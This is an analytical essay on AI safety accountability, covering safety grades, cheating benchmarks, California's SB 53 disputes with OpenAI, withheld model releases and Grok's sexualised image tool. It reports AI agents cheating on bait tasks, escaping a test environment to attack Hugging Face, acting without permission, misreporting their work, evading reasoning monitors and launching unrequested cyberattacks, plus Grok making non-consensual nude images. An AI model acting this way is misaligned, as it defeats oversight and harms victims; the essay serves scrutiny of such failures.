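No company has ever scored above a C+ in the index, so customers have no well-graded developer to switch to, just as they can't identify one from AISI's anonymous results. In existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophes that public testers worry about, three companies got a D or D+ and the other six failed. The reputational loss, R, depends on how a company compares with its competitors, so when everyone does badly, each company loses little, and the leaders lose almost nothing or may even gain. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

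The index names and ranks the companies, so journalists can at least single out the worst. When the December 2025 grades came out, the headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Shame shared among the companies protects those at the top of the table more than those at the bottom, and the top companies tend to have the most capable models.

### Graders who measure different things

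Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers only on what they disclose. OpenAI and Google, second and third in the safety index, scored zero on disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Developers of open-weight models outscored the others on average. But Mistral came last in the safety index, and told Axios that the safety index's method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Axios also noted that several of the safety index's reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A company with a bad grade can easily cite those views in its defence, although they don't make the grade wrong.

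Tests of behaviour also disagree. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, leaves bait, such as a ready-made answer, where an agent will find it. The instructions do not forbid using the bait, but using it defeats the purpose of the task. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a run in which a Claude Opus model failed seven times to design a protein, found another agent's designs, wrote that copying them would be wrong, and then opened the file.

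In September 2026, cheating rates on CheatBench ranged from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 per cent for Grok 4.6. The following month, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the best result at the time, and 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which came second. Gray Swan later put Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent and ranked four OpenAI models above it.

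The two tests differ partly because Gray Swan tested newer OpenAI models. Cheating rates also depend on the task. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of some game tasks but in every knowledge-work task, such as writing a report. Both tests put Grok near the bottom, and that agreement is more persuasive than either score alone. A developer near the top can usually find a ranking in which it does well, which makes readers less likely to believe the less favourable ones.

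### Better documents, unchanged models

The index relies mostly on what companies publish about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A developer that wants a better grade can therefore hire someone to write a fuller framework, which costs far less than delaying a model. The improvements that followed the index most closely, such as answering surveys and publishing a whistleblowing policy, were also inexpensive.

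Behavioural tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it more honest elsewhere. Results on one hazard are also weak evidence about another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating rate quoted from Gray Swan's tracker, while another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

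### The case for grading

Grading has one clear advantage over AISI's position because the institute that issues the grades works from public evidence, so a developer cannot punish it by withholding a model. A company can refuse to answer the survey, but participation is itself one of the 37 indicators, so refusing may lower its grade. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, but the partnership evidently did not keep a bad result out of the tracker. Nvidia's open-weight model came last on prompt injection, with attacks succeeding 94.3 per cent of the time.

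Repeated grades also create a record, which makes a promise to pause harder to forget. The index's reviewers compared successive versions of four companies' frameworks and showed that all four had weakened their commitments. Legislators can cite this when companies tell them that voluntary promises are enough. Businesses can use test results to choose between models even when the leading ones score badly, because the difference between a cheating rate of 4 per cent and one of 50 matters in practice. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that such comparisons will start a "race to the top".

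This defence is plausible for faults that customers care about and developers can fix cheaply. It is much less plausible for a decision to hold back a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the institute does not claim otherwise. When it published the July 2025 grades, Tegmark said self-regulation wasn't working and the only solution was legally binding safety standards. A year later the review panel welcomed new laws, including Illinois's requirement for independent audits, but warned that they would matter only if governments enforced them rigorously.

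## California's frontier AI law and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but companies still decide which models to release and how much risk to accept.

### What developers must publish and report

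AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers.

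The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

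| What a large developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year; changes and the reasons for them within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
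| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

Developers can use a system card as the report on a new model, and they may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. In the framework, they must describe their danger thresholds, the safeguards they apply when a model may cross one, and how they review both before a release. The state does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards.

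Only the two public documents can damage a developer's reputation directly. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summary that the state must publish from 2027 will be anonymized, as many of AISI's results are.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

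SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release, though California does have such powers over other technologies. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off California freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations went viral. Waymo then voluntarily took its cars off highways in its other markets.

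The Act also has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their word. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects employees who work on these risks if they take their concerns to the attorney general. This gives AI developers' safety staff something like the channel that American workers used after OSHA's press releases, though the first accusation came from outside the company.

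### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, this rating applies to a model that removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

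OpenAI put several safeguards in place, including automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026). These were mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

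OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the framework required the extra safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal safety experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so the safeguards were not required.

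The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could know this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and one of its earlier, less advanced models had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had been more cautious about hacking, where it assumed the model had dangerous capabilities because it could not rule them out. The two decisions may be consistent, since the model passed the hacking tests but did not show long-range autonomy on the substitutes. But if the substitutes are poor, a negative result is weak evidence for leaving out a safeguard.

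Other critics disputed the ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found the wording clear. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI released the system card with the model, so nobody outside the company had time to object beforehand.

A court might well have to decide what the framework meant. The Act's good-faith exception would not settle the case, because it applies to misleading statements, not to the separate duty to follow the framework.

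### What the attorney general has done since

In February the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As far as is publicly known, Bonta has not brought a case under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex in the ten months since, and OpenAI has neither withdrawn the model nor added the disputed safeguards. The lack of a public finding is also unsatisfactory for OpenAI, because if the accusation was wrong, no authority has corrected it.

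In May, OpenAI published new rules in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

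The Midas Project now alleged at least three violations during the year. Its new allegation was easier to check than the first, because anyone could search the system cards for the tiers. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it had not assigned tiers, and if it had assigned them without publishing them, it would have trouble showing that it had summarised its assessments as the Act requires.

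OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". It said the newer document explains how its practices meet specific regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. A developer with two sets of rules can also dispute which set is legally binding.

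Bonta's public action has concerned a different incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Constantin (2026), citing a Politico story, reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover it. Most of the Act's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

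OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It was also rewriting its safety rules after the attack. This is a larger change than any that followed the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Constantin attributes it to the escape.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the start of October, served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents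 more than 80 times during testing.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and injunctions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An injunction could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, which a penalty under SB 53 could not do. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

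### The fine compared with the gain from a release

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, and it applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. For the leading developers the share is much smaller. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Although this is investment and not revenue, $1 million is about one part in 183,000 of the two companies' half. Peloton's fine over its treadmill was 19 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The European Union can fine an AI developer a percentage of its worldwide turnover.

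The hypothetical developer in the first section expected to gain $400 million by releasing early, and had a 30 per cent chance of being exposed and losing $1 billion of business. Adding a fine of $1 million raises its expected loss from $300 million to $300.3 million. If the developer had no reputation to lose, the state would have to fine it for more than 1,300 violations to deter the release. The Act does not specify how to count violations, and a court might count each day or each missing document, but even a generous count would probably be far below 1,300.

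Nearly all the deterrence must therefore come from publicity. The law can make publicity more effective, because a court's ruling that a company broke the law is more convincing than a non-profit's reading of a technical document. If customers believed 90 per cent of findings instead of 50 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise from 30 to 54 per cent, and the expected loss would rise to about $540 million. The hypothetical developer would then hold the model back, but only if it expected the attorney general to sue and win soon enough to affect its sales. Nothing that followed the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would give a developer reason to expect that.

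### The incentive to promise vaguely

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that must obey its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. An outsider can check whether a company kept a promise to apply four named safeguards to every model with a High rating, but would struggle to prove that it broke a promise to apply "appropriate" ones.

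The two accusations against OpenAI could teach other developers to keep their frameworks vague. In February, the company could defend itself by pointing to ambiguous wording. The Midas Project's clearest accusation in September was based on the tiers, the most specific part of OpenAI's new framework. A competitor drafting its own framework might well decide to leave tiers out.

Defenders of the law can reply that outsiders can expose vagueness too. A large developer has to publish something on every subject the Act lists, so readers can see which parts are empty and compare them with other companies' versions. Calvin's criticism shows how this might work, because it made OpenAI's claim of ambiguity a further embarrassment for the company. A company that weakens its framework also has to publish its reasons, but it has 30 days to do so and may release a model under the new rules before outsiders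 have read them.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that wrote the safeguards into law in 2025 could not have known about the escapes of 2026, whereas a developer can update its framework in weeks.

How well exposure works depends on whether anyone punishes developers for vague frameworks. Low grades in the AI Safety Index did not stop xAI's safety practices from getting worse. SB 53's fine is too small to give developers much reason to be vague. They have more to fear from headlines saying they broke the law, so the publicity that deters violations also tempts them to promise less in their frameworks.

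### How California could check the promises

The state could reduce this problem by deciding how much detail a framework must contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), an assessment of the law by a group led by Scott Singer, discusses this as one of the early choices. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it on 10 November. The title describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

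The group supports this approach because governments face what it calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may be stuck with ineffective rules, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. In the meantime, disclosure produces evidence for better laws. But the group concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also wants the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

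Several of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works for Anthropic, another works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

Bonta's investigation suggests verification will be hard even with legal powers. He says in his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A regulator that must ask a company for evidence after an incident is in a weaker position than an inspector who was there beforehand.

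In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set standards for AI auditors and will require them to register from 2029. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of the scheme and to consider placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

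### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the state amended in March 2026, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. The main change from having SB 53 alone is that a second state can enforce such duties.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers will need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks, the first such requirement in any American state. National Law Review reports that the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will receive the full audits, and the public will get redacted summaries. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is under 1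 per cent of any large developer's revenue.

Audits could be a stronger deterrent than the higher fines. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked which safeguards OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas the Midas Project had to infer this from public documents. Customers would also have more reason to believe the auditor. But an annual audit may come many months after a release. It also measures compliance with the company's own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily unless the auditor or the state objects to the framework itself.

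These laws don't give any of the three states the power to order a frontier model off the market. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm.

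## Releases that companies held back without an order

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its most capable model, because it had done badly in the company's own safety tests. No authority is known to have ordered this. OpenAI had planned the launch for October, so the case looks like strong evidence that testers can stop a release without legal power.

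### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

The new model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's original story, reported that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. In a statement to CBS News, quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that pushes through obstacles but may do things nobody authorised.

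On 13 October Tom Duff Gordon gave MPs a shorter explanation. LBC reported him as saying that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough in alignment, meaning how closely a model does what people intend. Jain had described a slightly different problem, in which the model oversteps an ordinary customer's instructions. A model that refuses too little may instead help a criminal. Duff Gordon may just have been summarising loosely.

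Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may not remove the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called the halt one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

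OpenAI had another new model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched on 29 September at its annual conference for software developers (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that the model nearly matches the older GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. It released a new Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

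GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, also stayed on sale, although AISI published troubling findings about it on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision. In simulations, it carried out unrequested cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, OpenAI kept Astra on sale after a public body published findings that named the company, even though a private test result had led it to cancel the launch of a similar model.

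### The pressures on OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly examined the incident in September and concluded that stopping it gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the panel, that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but had not understood its significance.

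On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They said the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and asked it to stop the kind of internal hacking test that had led to the escape until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter was not a binding order, but the attorneys general can sue. Florida, one of the 15 states, had already sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), alleging that OpenAI had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children.

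Press coverage was at its worst in the week before the decision became public. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI disclosed further incidents at American federal agencies days later. OpenAI also reported that a model in training, which it said was not GPT-6.1 Astra, had reached the internet on 20 September, after which the company paused training of its most powerful models. On 28 September, the day the decision became public, OpenAI apologised to Australia for sharing its findings too late.

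New legislation was also a real prospect. In July two members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. On 22 September the House of Commons business committee sent OpenAI and three competitors ten questions, some about compulsory safety tests, Infobae reports. The committee gave them until 29 September to say whether they would appear at a hearing, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

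An earlier intervention may have mattered more than any bill. In June the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Altman told staff the government would approve early access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. OpenAI therefore knew that officials could delay a launch without waiting for Congress. But President Trump was publicly dismissing fears about AI as a "hoax", so the company had little reason to expect a strict federal law soon.

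OpenAI had also raised expectations itself. It launched GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman endorsed the idea. If OpenAI had released a less aligned model a few weeks later, journalists could have contrasted it with the launch claim and Altman's endorsement.

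### Which pressure caused the decision?

The simplest explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a defective product. Its known faults would have hurt paying customers, so the damage to OpenAI's reputation could have been large, going by the share price studies. A developer with no regulator to fear could reasonably have held it back too.

OpenAI also gave up less than it seemed to. GPT-6.1 Sol was ready, and OpenAI planned to build later models on the same base, so most of the work was not wasted. Still, Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that cancelling a launch just before the conference would hurt.

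The Hugging Face incident probably contributed to the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra through OpenAI's own procedures. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes safeguards that the company added after the incident, including better monitoring and training models to respect restrictions. By 3 September, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. If a similar check applied before public release, OpenAI may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed that check, regardless of that week's headlines.

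The attorneys general had complained about internal tests, and the state lawsuits concerned harm to chatbot users. Neither was aimed at this release, but both made it riskier to release a model with a known fault. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, any plaintiff harmed by it could have shown a court that the company's tests had found the model deceiving users and that the company sold it anyway.

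These explanations are compatible, and public statements cannot show which ones apply because a company would say it acted for safety in every case. Internal records might, and the table lists what one would expect to find in them under each explanation.

| Main cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| A defective product | OpenAI fixed the pass mark before the tests and had held back models that failed it in quieter times |
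| Fear of bad press | The decision closely followed particular stories, and similar faults got through when the press was not interested |
| Fear of lawsuits | Lawyers advised that a known fault would become evidence |
| Fear of new law or official intervention | Lobbyists or policy staff argued for restraint, and standards slipped when the threat receded |
| A small gain from releasing | OpenAI released models with similar faults when it had no substitute ready |

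Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers write such a record before each important decision. It would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. These records would help most with the second and fourth rows of the table, because a reader could compare decisions made under pressure with decisions made without it.

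Until then, GPT-6.1 Astra cannot show that reputation is enough. The hypothetical developer in the first section released early because it expected to gain $400 million by doing so and to lose $300 million through bad publicity. Suppose that exposure, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening, would also bring a 25 per cent chance of a new law costing the company $2 billion. This adds 0.3 × 0.25 × $2 billion, or $150 million, to the expected loss, bringing it to $450 million, so the developer holds the model back. It also holds back if there is no threat of law but a cheaper model is ready to launch, which cuts the gain from releasing to $250 million.

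Outsiders would see the same announcement in both cases. But if legislators took the first case as proof that no law was needed and dropped their bill, the developer's expected loss would return to $300 million and it would release its next unsafe model.

Commentators who prefer voluntary restraint can fairly point out that OpenAI's tests worked. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) emphasised that the company tested the model, did not clear it, and never gave the public access, but accepted that another company might have lower standards. The known cases are a biased sample, because a company that cancels a launch for safety reasons has good reason to announce it, while one that overrules its safety staff will probably keep quiet.

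### Mythos and a delayed training run

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos generally is better evidence of self-restraint for two reasons. The danger came from the model's skill at hacking, so most victims would have been strangers to the company, and reputational sanctions seem to be weakest when strangers are harmed. The legal threat was also lighter. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway 2026) describes how the Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling earlier safety rules. The New York Times first reported in May that the administration was considering official review of new models.

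Anthropic may have limited the release of Mythos for reasons other than fear for its reputation. Its managers may have been unwilling to cause harm whatever anyone said about them, or may have worried about being sued after a large cyberattack. The company also kept part of the gain from releasing the model, because approved organisations could still use it. Hatheway saw the episode as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives.

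On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

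If so, the delay differs from the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident, but the company could have been under pressure even without an incident. California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, and two days after the suit a parliamentary committee had called for a British regulator that could prohibit a model's deployment. Anthropic and its competitors were also in the news for losing control of their agents.

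The delay may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The forecast depends on a model of how AI research progresses, and nobody can check it yet. It also leaves out what Anthropic's researchers might learn about security and alignment during the delay, which was the stated purpose. But it suggests that a pause can sound like a large sacrifice and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive, particularly if other research and other companies carry on.

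### Danger as an advertisement

A developer can also benefit commercially from holding a model back. When it says that a model is too good at hacking to release, it tells customers and investors that the model is extremely good at hacking, and a security company may want to buy that capability. In the deterrence inequality, the announcement earns back part of G, the gain from releasing, so the developer loses less than G by holding back.

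Sceptics have long accused AI companies of exaggerating for commercial gain. A witness told MPs on 14 April 2026 that companies under pressure to make money were producing misleading hype and marketing. In September the former minister Darren Jones wrote that opinions about AI ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" ahead of stock market listings. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, raised a related suspicion about the exemption from competition law that Amodei wanted so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep others out.

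OpenAI says its actions prove its sincerity, and Duff Gordon told MPs that dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that the company was not racing to the bottom. A more persuasive denial came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. LBC reports that Coxon said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Jackson reaches the same conclusion on commercial grounds, arguing that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and OpenAI must have noticed. However, OpenAI seems to have kept investors' support. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), although it had postponed its stock market listing until the following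 year.

The charge fits Mythos much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. No customer wants a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI's announcement could make the company look conscientious but could hardly help sell the model. Anthropic's warning did advertise Mythos, but AISI's tests confirmed that the warning was accurate. A company can sincerely warn people and profit from doing so. However, companies profit most from such warnings when the danger comes from an impressive ability, which is a problem for anyone relying on them. A developer gains much less by admitting that its model is merely careless with other people's computers.

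### The company's own threshold

Jain said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for releases, but outsiders do not know how high that bar is. GPT-6.2 Astra shows why this matters. According to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. In some tests, the new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

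OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-6.2 Astra. The model may report its work much more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra did, and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But OpenAI may instead have accepted a level of dishonesty that it had rejected in September, because by November a competitor was about to list on the stock market and OpenAI had no other new Astra to sell. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark OpenAI applied each time, to know which explanation is right.

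Developers have changed their thresholds before, as when Anthropic and three others weakened their pledges to pause. A developer that keeps a strict threshold also cannot impose it on anyone else. Jackson expects Google, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, to be strongly tempted to push past safety concerns while trying to catch up. OpenAI's safety staff could stop GPT-6.1 Astra only because the company let them, and it could overrule them on the next model without telling anyone.

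## Grok's sexualised images: public outcry and national blocks in January 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that worried them, but xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In late December 2025 it gave its chatbot Grok a tool that let people edit photographs of strangers to make them appear undressed. Elon Musk, who owned xAI and also controlled the social network X, mocked the criticism. The images spread on X, where many people also complained about them. Within three weeks, ministers in several countries had condemned the images, regulators had opened investigations and three governments had blocked Grok.

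### How many images Grok made

Journalists had reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes from photographs on request. xAI made this easier in December with a button for editing any image on X. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* says the button appeared just before Christmas, while PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch to 29 December. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Some users also asked Grok to add blood and bruises.

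Several groups tried to measure the scale:

- AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, and examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- Another analysis followed Grok for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and arrived at 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour.
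- The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children, as Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports.

Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour, or 1.7 times the rate in the 24-hour analysis. The two analyses may have used different definitions of a sexualised image, and one day may not represent the whole period. Even the lower rate would produce almost 1.8 million images in 11 days. The figures for children are based on how old the people in the pictures looked, so they are not counts of images that a court would find illegal.

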